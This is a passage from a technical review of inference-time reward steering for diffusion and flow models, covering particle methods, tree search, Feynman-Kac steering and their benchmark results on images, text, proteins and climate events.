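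SVDD also works unchanged on discrete models, where it needs only one evaluation per candidate at each step, far fewer than guidance by enumeration. It picks each sample's next state from that sample's own candidates, whereas sequential Monte Carlo resamples across a whole group of particles.

### Making flow models random

All these methods need random steps, because otherwise the candidates would be identical. But many recent image models, including FLUX, are flow models, which generate images deterministically. They learn a velocity, the direction and speed at which a noisy sample should move, and follow it without adding noise.

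Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Flow Models via Stochastic Generation and Rollover Budget Forcing*, add the randomness without retraining. In a flow model, time t runs from 1 to 0 and the noisy sample is x_t = (1−t) x_0 + t ε. The velocity v(x_t) predicts the average of ε − x_0, which also determines the score:

∇ log p_t(x_t) = −(x_t + (1−t) v(x_t)) / t

A random step of length Δ is then

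x_{t−Δ} = x_t − Δ v(x_t) + ½ Δ g² ∇ log p_t(x_t) + g √Δ z

where z is standard Gaussian noise and g sets how much of it to add. As the steps shrink, the pull along the score offsets the spreading effect of the noise, so the distribution at each t is the same for every g. Kim and colleagues used g = 3t², which adds the most noise early on.

They also replaced the flow model's noise schedule with that of a diffusion model, which has more noise at any given t, so that the candidates differ more. The same network still works with the new schedule if the sampler rescales the network's input and evaluates the network at the time when the original schedule had the same signal-to-noise ratio. Both changes improved selection in most tests. Flow models also have an advantage because their predicted clean samples tend to be sharper at intermediate steps, which makes them easier to score.

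### Deciding where to spend evaluations

SCG and SVDD use the same number of candidates at every step. Kim and colleagues found that the number needed to improve on the current predicted reward varied greatly between steps and between runs. Their method, rollover budget forcing, first gives each step an equal quota of network calls. It draws candidates one at a time and moves on as soon as one has a higher predicted reward than the current sample. Unused calls roll over to the next step. If the quota runs out without an improvement, the sampler continues from the best candidate it has drawn.

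They tested this on 100 prompts that ask FLUX for specific numbers of objects. The reward was minus the sum of squared differences between the requested and detected counts, which has no useful gradient. These are the shares of images with every count correct:

| Network calls per image | Best-of-N | Rollover budget forcing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 41% |
| 100 | 51% | 59% |
| 300 | 57% | 72% |
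| 500 | 58% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 59% | 88% |

Best-of-N nearly stopped improving after 300 calls. It used the original deterministic sampler, so the gap between it and rollover budget forcing doesn't isolate the effect of the rollover rule. But in a separate comparison with 500 calls, rollover budget forcing was also more accurate than SVDD and the other selection methods that used the same random steps.

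The same detection system supplied the reward and measured accuracy, so some of the gain could come from exploiting its mistakes. A separate model that checks images against their prompts showed a much smaller difference at 1,000 calls, 0.777 against 0.759. Generating one image with 500 calls took about 13 minutes.

*Leveraging Inference-Time Compute for Diffusion Models via Global Scheduling of Denoising Trajectories* (2026) offers a theory of how to divide the budget. It approximates the expected gain from K candidates at one step as the step's sensitivity times the average maximum of K standard Gaussian samples. That maximum is 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100, so going from 4 to 16 candidates adds about as much as going from 16 to 100. The average maximum grows like √(2 log K) for large K.

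The sensitivity depends on how much noise the step adds and how strongly the reward responds to it. The theory expresses that response as a gradient, which would be zero for a reward that is a count. But in the theory, the variance of the candidates' scores also estimates the squared sensitivity, and a sampler can compute this variance for any reward. Consistent with the theory, the candidates in the music study had nearly equal losses in the first 250 steps, so extra candidates there would have been wasted.

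### Tree search

Step-by-step selection never returns to a discarded candidate, so an early mistake is permanent. The early choices also rest on the least accurate value estimates. Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025) found in *Diffusion Tree Sampling* that even for a simple two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, the predicted clean sample was essentially random at high noise.

To look further ahead, Uehara and colleagues suggest running the base model for k more steps from each candidate and scoring the cleaner prediction that results. A larger k gives better estimates but takes more computation. According to *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (2026), DSearch keeps several partial samples, then gradually reduces their number while drawing more candidates from each. This delays committing to one path but still does not allow going back.

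To go back to an earlier step, a sampler needs a record of what it has tried. The possible denoising paths form a tree, with noisy states as nodes and random steps as branches. Even with 4 choices at each of 50 steps, there are about 10^30 paths, too many to try them all. Monte Carlo tree search, used in game-playing programs, explores the more promising branches more often. According to *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search* (2025), the number of network calls in a full tree search of this kind grows with the square of the number of denoising steps.

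The method of Jain and colleagues repeats four operations:

1. **Selection:** start at the root and move down the tree, choosing each child with probability proportional to exp(V), where V is its current estimated soft value.
2. **Expansion:** on reaching a node that still has room for more children, draw a new one from the base model.
3. **Rollout:** finish the sample with ordinary denoising steps and add the whole path to the tree.
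4. **Backup:** compute the reward of the finished sample and update the values along the path, from the end back to the start.

The backup sets the exponential of a parent's value to the average of the exponentials of its children's values, which is the relation between soft values at neighbouring steps. If one of four children has a value of 5 and the others 0, the parent's value becomes log((exp(5) + 3)/4) ≈ 3.6. The search is then about 38 times as likely to select this parent next as it is to select a sibling with value 0. A good result found late in sampling can thus correct a choice made at high noise.

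If the reward is bounded, the samples follow the tilted distribution exactly in the limit of infinitely many runs, which greedy selection does not guarantee. A second version searches for a single high-reward sample by always following the most promising branch. On small images of requested classes, the first version matched the FID of the best competing method with up to 10 times less computation. On text-to-image generation and text completion, the second matched best-of-N with up to 5 times less computation.

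Tree search also suits slow or strict simulators better than SCG does, because it evaluates the reward only once per run, and always on a finished sample rather than a blurred prediction.

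## Sequential Monte Carlo: weighting and resampling partial samples

With stepwise selection, a sample that went wrong early keeps its share of the computation until the end. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) runs K partial samples, called particles, side by side and shifts computation from the weak ones to the promising ones. Each round has three operations:

1. Propose: draw a next state for every particle from a proposal distribution, for instance the base model's own random step.
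2. Weight: compute a weight for each new state from its estimated reward.
3. Resample: draw K particles from the current ones, with replacement and with probability proportional to weight.

Resampling copies particles with high weights and drops those with low weights. The copies are identical at first, but the fresh noise in the next random step separates them.

### One round with four particles

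Suppose four particles have estimated rewards of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 when they are first weighted. A particle with estimated reward r gets the weight exp(λ r). At λ = 1 the weights are 1, 1.65, 2.72 and 7.39, and dividing by their sum gives 0.08, 0.13, 0.21 and 0.58. Resampling then makes, on average, 2.3 copies of the best particle and 0.3 of the worst.

The effective sample size measures how evenly the particles share the weight:

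ESS = (Σ w_k)² / Σ w_k²

The effective sample size equals K when all weights are the same and 1 when one particle has all the weight. Here it is 2.5, but at λ = 10 the best particle has 99.995% of the weight and it falls to 1.0. After resampling, all four particles are then almost certainly copies of the same noisy state, and the sampler can't recover the other three states if that one's estimated reward was wrong.

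Resampling also adds randomness. At λ = 1, four independent draws miss the best particle about 3% of the time. Systematic resampling avoids this by dividing a line into segments proportional to the weights and picking the particles at four equally spaced points, all shifted by one random offset. Here, that always keeps at least two copies of the best particle. Many samplers resample only when the effective sample size drops below a threshold such as K/2. Under that rule, the particles at λ = 1 would keep their weights, and the sampler would multiply them by the next round's weights.

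From the second round on, a particle's weight depends only on the change in its estimated reward. If the estimate rises from 1 to 1.5, the weight is exp(0.5λ). When the weights along a whole path are multiplied, the intermediate estimates cancel and only exp(λ r(x_0)) remains. If the previous estimate were not subtracted, the same reward would count again in every round. In *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo*, Yadala Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth (2026) identify this mistake in an algorithm from the tutorial by Uehara and colleagues and point out that it biases the samples even with infinitely many particles.

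### Why weighting only at the end fails

Importance sampling, the simplest particle method, runs the base model to the end and then weights each sample by exp(λ r(x_0)). This is correct with enough particles, but Wu and colleagues note that the number required grows exponentially with KL(p_λ ‖ p), the divergence of the target from the base model.

The KL divergence is the average of log(p_λ/p) over samples from the target p_λ, so at a typical target sample the density of the base model p is about exp(KL) times lower than the target's. The base model therefore needs roughly exp(KL) draws to produce a sample in such a region. This relation is exact for a pass/fail reward. If the base model's samples pass with probability ρ, the divergence of the passing samples from all samples is log(1/ρ), and it takes 1/ρ draws on average to get one pass. A divergence of 5 requires about 150 particles, 10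 requires 22,000, and 20 requires almost 500 million.

Weighting samples during denoising divides this gap into smaller ones. A one-in-a-million target has a divergence of 13.8. Twenty rounds that each discard half the particles give the same degree of selection, since 2^20 is about a million. This works only if the reward estimates are accurate enough to pick the right half while the samples are still noisy.

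### Twisting

The base model's proposal ignores the reward, so many particles may move in bad directions before resampling removes them. Twisting changes the proposal as well as the weights, using an estimate V̂_t(x_t) of the soft value. If the particle's next state comes from a proposal q, its weight is

w = [p(x_{t−1} | x_t) / q(x_{t−1} | x_t)] × exp(V̂_{t−1}(x_{t−1}) − V̂_t(x_t))

The first factor corrects for the proposal in the same way as in soft value-based decoding. The second is the change in estimated value. At the last step, V̂_0 must equal λ r(x_0) so that the path's total weight is correct.

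Now suppose the soft values are exact and q is the ideal steered step. Then

q(x_{t−1} | x_t) = p(x_{t−1} | x_t) exp(V_{t−1}(x_{t−1}) − V_t(x_t))

w = exp(V_t(x_t) − V_{t−1}(x_{t−1})) × exp(V_{t−1}(x_{t−1}) − V_t(x_t)) = 1

All weights are equal, so a single particle is an exact sample from the tilted distribution, provided the starting noise also follows its own tilted distribution. With approximate values the weights vary, and worse approximations take more particles to correct.

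### The Twisted Diffusion Sampler

The Twisted Diffusion Sampler (TDS; Wu et al., 2023) estimates the soft value by scoring the predicted clean sample, V̂_t(x_t) = λ r(x̂_0(x_t)). This estimate is biased early in sampling. TDS proposes each new sample by taking the base model's random step with the mean shifted by σ_t² g_t, where g_t is the gradient of V̂_t with respect to x_t. With one particle, this is the kind of gradient guidance used in diffusion posterior sampling. Weighting and resampling correct the guidance errors when there are more particles.

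If the proposal has the same variance as the base step, the weight takes a simple form, which Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026) derive in *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*:

log w = V̂_{t−1}(x_{t−1}) − V̂_t(x_t) − ½ σ_t² ‖g_t‖² − σ_t g_t · z

Here z is the random noise drawn in the step. The sampler has already computed g_t and z, so the correction needs no extra network calls. The gradient helps by making the weights vary less. When z happens to point in the direction of g_t, it raises the estimated value by about σ_t g_t · z, and the last term subtracts the same amount. If the proposal is the base step, the last two terms disappear and this random change stays in the weights.

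The weighted particles converge to the tilted distribution as their number goes to infinity, according to the main theorem. The theorem requires that the final estimate equal the true reward, that the factors exp(V̂_{t−1} − V̂_t) be positive and bounded, and that the gradients of the estimates be bounded. It also requires a proposal slightly wider than the base step, though Wu and colleagues think this condition is unnecessary and used equal widths in their experiments. The intermediate value estimates do not have to be accurate. The limit is a tilted version of the trained base model's distribution, so it keeps that model's errors about the data.

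The theorem gives no guarantee for 4 or 16 particles. In two-dimensional tests with known answers, the squared error of TDS with K particles fell in proportion to 1/K, while the error of gradient guidance stayed the same however many samples it drew. But the error of plain importance sampling fell at the same rate as that of TDS in the one test where it applied, so the rate alone is a poor guide to how many particles a hard target requires.

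### Results on images and proteins

On handwritten digits, most images that gradient guidance generated for the class 7 did not look like a 7. TDS improved on gradient guidance with as few as two particles, and its classification accuracy was almost perfect with 64. However, its effective sample size dropped by half in the last few steps. On the task of completing a partly hidden digit, the effective sample size fell to about 1, so the final particles were nearly all copies of one another. Stopping ten steps early and returning the predicted clean sample preserved more variety.

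The results on ImageNet were weaker. Wu and colleagues compared TDS with classifier guidance, both at a guidance scale of 10 and with 100 steps:

| Method | Classification accuracy | FID | Inception score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDS, 16 particles | 99.90% | 26.65 | 64.03 |
| TDS, 1 particle | 99.63% | 26.05 | 44.45 |
| Classifier guidance | 99.17% | 14.03 | 100.33 |

The unguided model has an FID of 26.21, so TDS made the images match the class without improving FID. Wu and colleagues suspect that the 16 particles in a run are too similar because they share ancestors. That cannot be the whole explanation, because images from single-particle runs are independent and their FID is just as high. Classifier guidance had the advantage of using a classifier trained on noisy images, while TDS used the same network only in its setting for clean images.

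The protein experiments tested motif scaffolding. A motif is a small group of atoms that gives a protein its function, and the scaffold is the rest of the protein, which must be designed to hold the motif in place. TDS used eight particles to steer FrameDiff, which had not been trained for this task, and was compared with RFdiffusion, which had. A design counted as a success if software could find an amino-acid sequence for it whose predicted structure closely matched the design.

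TDS and RFdiffusion each had the higher success rate on 11 of 24 benchmark problems, and both failed completely on the other two. Excluding those two, TDS did better on 9 of the 12 problems with fewer than 100 residues (amino-acid units), and RFdiffusion did better on 8 of the 10 longer ones. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the base models, because FrameDiff's long proteins are less often usable even without steering.

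TDS had a higher success rate with more particles on the one problem tested with different numbers of them. The definition of the reward mattered just as much. TDS averaged the likelihood over up to 1,000 possible positions of the motif in the chain and 100 rotations. With a single fixed position or a single rotation, its success rate on that problem was zero.

### Proposals without a gradient

All these experiments used the gradient of a differentiable reward. The gradient enters only through the proposal, however. If the base model's own step takes the proposal's place, p/q equals 1 and the weight becomes

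w = exp(λ r(x̂_0(x_{t−1})) − λ r(x̂_0(x_t)))

This version requires only values of the reward, so the reward can be a count or the output of a docking program. The convergence proof also becomes easier, since it requires positive, bounded weights and any bounded reward provides them. Feynman-Kac steering builds on this version and offers several ways to turn rewards into weights.

Avoiding the gradient can help even when the reward is differentiable. When Wu and colleagues tried to apply TDS to RFdiffusion, the gradients through the network were so unstable that even single particles often diverged.

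The disadvantage is that the proposal no longer steers the particles, so good ones must arise by chance. Gleich and Schmidler tested both situations, using multilevel estimates instead of scoring the predicted clean sample. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the base model's step was a good enough proposal. With 16 particles, a separate classifier assigned 95.6% of the images to the requested class, compared with 77.1% for the best gradient-guided baseline. Resampling took place only four times, between steps 60 and 30 of 100, because the weights were nearly equal before that and the values changed little afterwards.

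But about one unguided image in ten already belongs to any given CIFAR-10 class, so such a class is not a rare target. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Gleich and Schmidler returned to a gradient-guided proposal. On six classes, weighting and resampling four particles from this proposal raised the success rate from 20.2% to 58.3%.

Their work also suggests why the effective sample size of TDS collapses near the end. Scoring the predicted clean sample leads the particles towards a distribution that differs from the true target, and the final weights have to correct the whole difference at once. With the multilevel estimates, the effective sample size stayed stable.

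### Learning the twisting function

Another way to improve the proposal is to learn V̂_t from the particles. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this in rounds. Each round runs the particles, computes the weight of every complete path and trains a small network to make the high-weight paths more likely in the next round. The training uses the reward's values but not its gradient.

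In early rounds, one path tends to have nearly all the weight, and the network would learn from that path alone. Wang and colleagues therefore limit how far the sampler may move in one round, measured by KL divergence. The best update within this limit raises every weight to a power between 0 and 1. In the four-particle example at λ = 10, a power of 0.1 gives the same weights as λ = 1 and raises the effective sample size from 1.0 to 2.5.

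The experiments used a text diffusion model, with perplexity as the main reward. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts a text, and lower values indicate more fluent text. Three rounds of 16 particles reached a perplexity of 29.8, compared with 36.7 for Feynman-Kac steering with 48 particles and 104.4 without steering. The texts were less varied than those from Feynman-Kac steering, with a share of distinct word pairs of 0.77 compared with 0.83.

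### Nested sampling for discrete models

Yadala Chanchu and colleagues improve the proposal without any training. They generate M candidates for each particle's next state and select one, as in soft value-based decoding. The particle's weight is the average of its M candidates' weights, which is less noisy than the weight of one random successor. Resampling across all particles uses these averages.

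In a discrete diffusion model, the extra candidates take little computation because the network outputs probabilities for every token and the sampler can draw from them repeatedly. With four particles and eight candidates each, the generated text had a perplexity of 42.3, compared with 49.0 for plain SMC and 55.5 for best-of-N. The methods used the same number of network passes but not the same number of reward evaluations, so the advantage could disappear if the reward came from a slow simulator.

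Adding particles can help more than adding candidates. The goal of a second test was to make the model write toxic text, which it rarely does by itself. Nesting raised the success rate with four particles from 25% to 39%, while plain SMC with eight particles reached 57%.

### Better starting noise

SMC normally starts from ordinary noise. This does little harm when many random steps follow, but few-step models determine much of the image at the start. If only a tiny share of starting points leads to a high reward, a small group of particles will probably contain none of them. Oh, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment*, prove that in this case the KL divergence between the ideal and ordinary distributions of starting noise is large, so even with good twisting in later steps, SMC would need a huge number of particles.

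PATHS searches for better starting noise before SMC begins. It repeatedly proposes small changes to a noise vector and accepts or rejects them by the Metropolis rule, which sets the acceptance probability so that, over time, the visited vectors follow the tilted distribution. Such a search easily gets stuck, for instance on an image with three of five requested objects. PATHS therefore runs four searches in parallel and divides the reward by a different temperature in each, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The higher-temperature searches move more freely because the reward has little effect on which changes they accept.

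Searches at neighbouring temperatures regularly attempt to swap their vectors. A swap always succeeds if the hotter search's vector has the higher reward. Between temperatures 1 and 2, a swap that would lower the colder search's λr by 2 succeeds with probability exp(−1) ≈ 0.37. High-reward vectors thus pass to the coldest search, which supplies the starting particles.

Oh and colleagues prompted a four-step version of FLUX to generate images with given numbers of objects, and allowed each method 1,000 reward evaluations. The average counting error was 1.34 with PATHS and 2.08 with TDS. The network that counted the objects also supplied the reward, but a separate measure of agreement with the prompt improved too, from 0.55 to 0.67. On the simpler prompts, ordinary searches without swaps had a lower counting error than PATHS.

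PATHS uses the reward's gradient to propose changes, but its acceptance and swap rules need only the reward's values. In principle, the searches could therefore run on random changes alone, though they would probably progress more slowly.

### Metropolis moves for rare events

Resampling removes bad particles but leaves identical copies behind. Subedi and colleagues follow it with a few small random moves, each accepted or rejected by the Metropolis rule. These spread the copies out without changing the distribution they represent, apart from small approximation errors. In a toy problem, the moves gave the lowest variance at every number of particles and increased the number of network calls by only 1.6%.

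The aim here is to estimate the probability of a rare event, which SMC can do with almost no extra computation. The average weight estimates the normalising constant Z of the tilted distribution. Dividing each particle's weight by exp(λ r(x_0)) and averaging over all particles, with those outside the event counted as zero, estimates the event's probability under the base model. This estimate is unbiased for any steering reward, though a bad reward makes it noisier.

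Subedi and colleagues applied the method to a climate model's July weather in the Pacific Northwest. For a combination of heat and dryness with a probability of about 1.4 in 100,000, runs with 1,024 particles had a relative error of 8%. Unguided sampling would need about 11 million samples for the same accuracy. After accounting for the extra computation each guided sample needs, the method was 1,413 times faster than unguided sampling. For an event with a probability of 0.3%, it was 9 times faster.

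A reward that records only whether an event has happened is flat on either side of the threshold, so Subedi and colleagues replace the sharp threshold with a smooth curve whose width includes the remaining uncertainty about x_0, as in the soft value. The final weights correct for this replacement. The proposal still requires the thresholded quantity to be differentiable, as average temperature is, so a docking score from an outside program would not qualify.

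### Correcting classifier-free guidance

Particle weights can also correct the mismatch between the samples from classifier-free guidance and its intended sharpened distribution. Feynman-Kac correctors calculate how quickly the guided samples drift away from the sharpened noisy distributions at each point and adjust the particles' weights to compensate. They are named after a formula in probability theory that turns such an adjustment into weighted random paths.

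Mattar and Freedman (2026), in *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors*, give a general expression for the adjustment. For classifier-free guidance with a constant γ, it simplifies to an increase in the log weight, at each small step, of

½ β_t γ(γ−1) ‖∇log p_t(x_t | c) − ∇log p_t(x_t)‖²

At γ = 1 the correction is zero, because this is ordinary conditional sampling. When γ > 1, particles gain weight where the label changes the score a lot. Guidance already computes the noise predictions that give the two scores, so the correction needs no extra network calls and no reward.

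For guided DDIM, the accumulated weight exactly cancels the penalty factor in Jiang and Ma's formula. In the Gaussian example with unconditional variance 4 and γ = 2, the guided samples' density is proportional to exp(−2 x_0²) and their weights are proportional to exp(1.125 x_0²). The product is proportional to exp(−0.875 x_0²), the density of the sharpened distribution, which has variance 0.57.

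This example also shows why the correction should not be left until the end. The weights grow so fast with x_0 that their variance is infinite, and a few outlying particles would dominate any finite group. Resampling at many noise levels spreads the correction over small steps, but it needs a random sampler such as DDPM so that copies of the same particle become different samples.

Mattar and Freedman extend the correctors to other combinations of several models, such as mixtures and ratios, and their samples closely matched the known answers in Gaussian tests. They also tilt the corrected distribution toward a reward by adding the change in the reward's estimated value to the same log weight, again without using the reward's gradient.

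## Feynman-Kac steering and its results with arbitrary rewards

Sequential Monte Carlo needs only the reward's values when the base model's own steps serve as the proposal. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) used this fact to build a general method, Feynman-Kac steering, in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, and tested it on images and text. The user decides how to turn scores into weights, when to resample, and how to score samples that are still noisy. Some versions reproduce earlier methods, such as the Twisted Diffusion Sampler, which uses a gradient-guided proposal.

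### Potentials

A potential G_t is the factor that multiplies a particle's weight at step t. It may depend on the particle's whole path so far. The potentials along a path must satisfy one condition:

G_T × G_{T−1} × … × G_0 = exp(λ r(x_0))

Any potentials that meet it lead to the tilted distribution as the number of particles grows. With few particles the choice matters, because it determines which ones survive the early rounds. Write r̂(x_t) for the estimated reward of a noisy state. Singhal and colleagues compare three potentials:

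- Difference: exp(λ × the change in r̂ since the last scoring). A particle gains weight when its estimate has just risen.
- Max: exp(λ × the highest r̂ so far). A particle that once looked good keeps its advantage.
- Sum: exp(λ × the total of all r̂ so far). A particle gains most from looking good early and staying good.

With the difference potential, the intermediate rewards cancel along the path, but the max and sum potentials count the same reward in every round. Their last potential is therefore exp(λ r(x_0)) divided by the product of all the earlier ones.

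Suppose particle A has an estimated reward of 2 throughout, while particle B's estimate rises from 0 to 1 to 1.5 and stays there. At λ = 1, and counting the estimate before the first scoring as 0, their potentials are:

| Scoring | Estimates (A, B) | Difference | Max | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 0 | 7.4, 1 | 7.4, 1 | 7.4, 1 |
| Second | 2, 1 | 1, 2.7 | 7.4, 2.7 | 55, 2.7 |
| Third | 2, 1.5 | 1, 1.6 | 7.4, 4.5 | 403, 12 |
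| Finished sample | 2, 1.5 | 1, 1 | 0.018, 0.37 | 0.00005, 0.14 |
| Product | | 7.4, 4.5 | 7.4, 4.5 | 7.4, 4.5 |

The products are equal, as they must be. But in the second and third rounds, the difference potential gives more weight to B, although A is better. Singhal and colleagues consider this a weakness for bounded rewards, since a particle that reaches the maximum early cannot increase its reward further. Max and sum avoid this problem, but the potential in their last round cannot bring B back if an earlier round dropped it, so with few particles they select more strongly than the value of λ implies.

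The max potential did best in the image tests. With four particles on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the average GenEval score of all particles was 0.616 with max, 0.578 with difference and 0.569 with sum. Max also led on the three other models, though its particles were less diverse than those from the difference potential.

### When to resample

Neighbouring states in a long denoising run hardly differ, so comparing particles at every step is of little use. Singhal and colleagues set the potential to 1 except at a few chosen steps. For images, they resampled five times in 100 steps, including once at the end, which gave copied particles time to diverge and kept the overhead small. Generating four steered images with Stable Diffusion 2.1 took 17.4 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 15.6 seconds for four independent images.

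The best time to resample depends on when the base model fixes the feature that the reward measures. *SteerX* (Park, Go and colleagues, 2025) steers video models towards geometrically consistent scenes. Its reward function reconstructs a three-dimensional scene from the predicted frames and measures how well the scene matches them. With four particles on HunyuanVideo, resampling early raised geometric consistency from 0.911 to 0.964, while resampling late gave 0.931, the same as best-of-four. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to the model fixing the camera's path early.

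The results were different for still images. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, concentrating the resampling in the early steps gave an average GenEval score of 0.552, while spreading it out gave 0.578. On Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), the two schedules scored about the same.

### Scoring a noisy state

Singhal and colleagues estimate the reward of a noisy state in three ways. The simplest is to score the predicted clean sample.

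The second is to draw N clean samples from the noisy state and take the log of the average of exp(r). This is slow for image models, which have to finish denoising each sample. It is faster for masked text models, because one network pass gives probabilities for every hidden word and the sampler can fill the gaps N times from that pass. However, the sampler then chooses each word independently, so the completed text may not read well.

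The third option is a learned predictor of exp(r(x_0)), like the surrogate Ouyang and colleagues train. Singhal and colleagues fit the predictor to real data with added noise instead of generated samples, which is valid to the extent that the base model reproduces the data.

### Text-to-image results

The main image experiment used ImageReward, the model of human preferences, both to weight the particles and to pick the final image. GenEval, the test of how well images match their prompts, served as a separate check. Singhal and colleagues used four particles, λ = 10, the max potential and the reward of the predicted clean sample. The last column gives the share of the total improvement that best-of-four achieves without any resampling along the way:

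| Base model | One sample | Best-of-four | Steered, four particles | Share from best-of-four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.441 | 0.546 | 0.549 | 97% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.448 | 0.524 | 0.546 | 77% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.510 | 0.617 | 0.629 | 90% |
| SDXL | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.649 | 85% |

Most of the gain therefore comes from generating four images and keeping the best. The same holds for the paper's headline comparison, in which a steered Stable Diffusion 2.1 beats a single sample from SDXL, a model three times its size, but so does best-of-four on the smaller model. The paper reports that the steered small model is also faster, at 9.1 seconds against 11.5, but its timing table shows that this required two graphics cards and that steering was slower on one. Steering and best-of-four also both scored above fine-tuned versions of the base models.

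GenEval may not be precise enough to measure the remaining gap of 0.003 to 0.022. *EPIC* (2026), which presents another way of steering image models, calls the benchmark substantially saturated. In an audit of 227 of its own images that GenEval's checker had rejected, a language model judged that 190 met the requirements. That error rate may not apply to the older Stable Diffusion models, but it is a reason to doubt differences in the third decimal place.

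Steering has a clearer advantage for someone who wants several good images. The four steered images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 had an average ImageReward score of 0.891, about the same as the single best of four independent images (0.888). But the steered images were much more alike than the independent ones, with an average squared distance between CLIP features of 0.087 compared with 0.318.

Feynman-Kac steering showed even less benefit over best-of-N when retested on newer models. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) ran plain Feynman-Kac steering with four particles on two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and on FLUX. When the reward was an aesthetic score, the steered images scored slightly lower on it than the best-of-N images for all three models, for example 5.94 against 5.98 on FLUX. With HPSv2, another preference model, the two methods' rewards differed by at most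 0.001.

### A rare attribute in text

The picture changes when the base model almost never produces what the reward asks for. Singhal and colleagues steered MDLM, a masked text diffusion model, towards toxic language, as a way of finding rare harmful outputs before a model is released. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward, and a second classifier, trained on other data, provided a check. Each text was 50 tokens long:

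| Method | Flagged by the reward classifier | Flagged by the held-out classifier |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Best-of-eight | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Eight steered particles, 4 completions per score | 53.4% | 48.3% |
| Eight steered particles, 16 completions per score | 64.7% | 51.7% |

If each independent sample had a 0.3% chance of being flagged, it would take about 250 samples to match the 53.4% rate achieved with eight steered particles. The steered text was no less fluent than the base model's, with a perplexity of 74 compared with 85.

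Resampling helps when good samples are too rare for a small independent batch to contain one. The Stable Diffusion models satisfy about half of the GenEval prompts without it. If every prompt succeeded half the time, four independent images would include a good one 94% of the time, and the sampler would only have to recognise it. Eight independent texts from MDLM, however, usually don't include a toxic one, so choosing among finished samples achieves little. Resampling can copy a text that is slightly closer to the target and continue from it in the next round.

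Fluency is an intermediate case, in which four steered particles did about as well as best-of-eight across three fluency rewards and two text models. One of these rewards relied on a table of how often three-word sequences occur, so it had no gradient. Steering MDLM with this reward lowered perplexity, measured by a separate language model, from 85.3 to 40.3, compared with 52.1 for best-of-four and 45.9 for best-of-eight.

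The advantage on rare attributes shrinks for longer texts. Yadala Chanchu and colleagues repeated the toxicity test on the same model with eight particles. The success rate of plain particle steering fell from 57% when the classifier scored 50 tokens to 29% when it scored 300.

### Rewards that give partial credit

Steering can build on partial progress only if the reward reflects it. Mark, Galustian and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac-Flow*, tested this with a flow model whose samples form one cluster at each corner of a d-dimensional cube. They tried to steer samples to the one corner where all coordinates are positive. The cube has 2^d corners, so the target quickly becomes rare as d grows.

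One reward was a step function, with the maximum value in the target region and a fixed penalty everywhere else. Steering beat importance sampling on this reward but began to fail once there were more clusters than particles. The other reward subtracted the total amount by which coordinates fell below zero, so a sample with one wrong coordinate scored better than a sample with five. Steering with this reward reached the right corner with few particles, even in high dimensions.

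The second reward has a gradient, but the sampler never used it. A count of the negative coordinates would probably also have worked, since it too separates one error from five, even though its gradient is zero almost everywhere. If so, Feynman-Kac steering can work with a flat reward. A pass/fail reward is still a problem when passes are rare, because all particles have the same weight until one passes. If a simulator can count the constraints a design violates, that count is a better reward than the pass/fail result.

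Mark and colleagues then applied the method to chemical reactions. Their base model, GoFlow, predicts the arrangement of atoms at the top of a reaction's energy barrier. Many molecules exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and GoFlow often produced the wrong one. The reward computes the signed volume of the tetrahedron formed by an atom's four neighbours. The sign depends on handedness, and the reward penalises the wrong sign. GoFlow is deterministic, so Mark and colleagues made its steps random, as Kim and colleagues did for FLUX.

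Steering reduced the share of reactions with a clear handedness error from 9.0% to 0.7%. A broader measure, which includes atoms whose handedness changes during the reaction, fell from 27.8% to 5.8%. The reference structures have error rates of 0.8% and 6.3% on these measures, so little room for improvement remains. The comparison did not include best-of-N, but choosing among a few finished structures might have worked nearly as well, because GoFlow made a mistake in only about half of the reactions where handedness matters.

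### Particles compared with gradients

ImageReward is a neural network, so Singhal and colleagues could also steer with its gradient. They compared the two approaches on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Method | ImageReward | GenEval | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 0.187 | 0.44 | 2.4 |
| Gradient guidance, one sample | 0.668 | 0.45 | 20 |
| Four particles, no gradient | 0.898 | 0.54 | 8.1 |
| Four particles, gradient-guided proposal | 1.290 | 0.56 | 55 |

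Particles without a gradient reached a higher reward than gradient guidance in less than half the time. Resampling again explains only part of this advantage, since best-of-four also beat gradient guidance, scoring 0.737 in 7.3 seconds. The gradient raised the reward considerably but barely changed GenEval, which suggests that much of its effect was specific to ImageReward. Combining particles with gradient guidance gave by far the highest reward, but took almost seven times as long as particles alone.

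This ranking does not always hold. Goyal and colleagues found that using gradients gave better aesthetic scores than selection in a fifth of the time. The Stable Diffusion 1.5 result still shows that working without gradients need not give a worse outcome.

On text, gradient guidance hurt fluency more than particle steering did. SSD-LM is a text diffusion model that works on continuous values, so it can use gradients. Guiding it towards toxicity with gradients got 22.6% of its texts flagged by the held-out classifier, but raised perplexity from 23.2 to 40.3. Steering with eight particles and no gradient got 29.7% flagged at a perplexity of 23.9. The particles' steps all came from the base model, whereas the gradient pushed SSD-LM towards text the model would rarely generate.

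### What learned scores add

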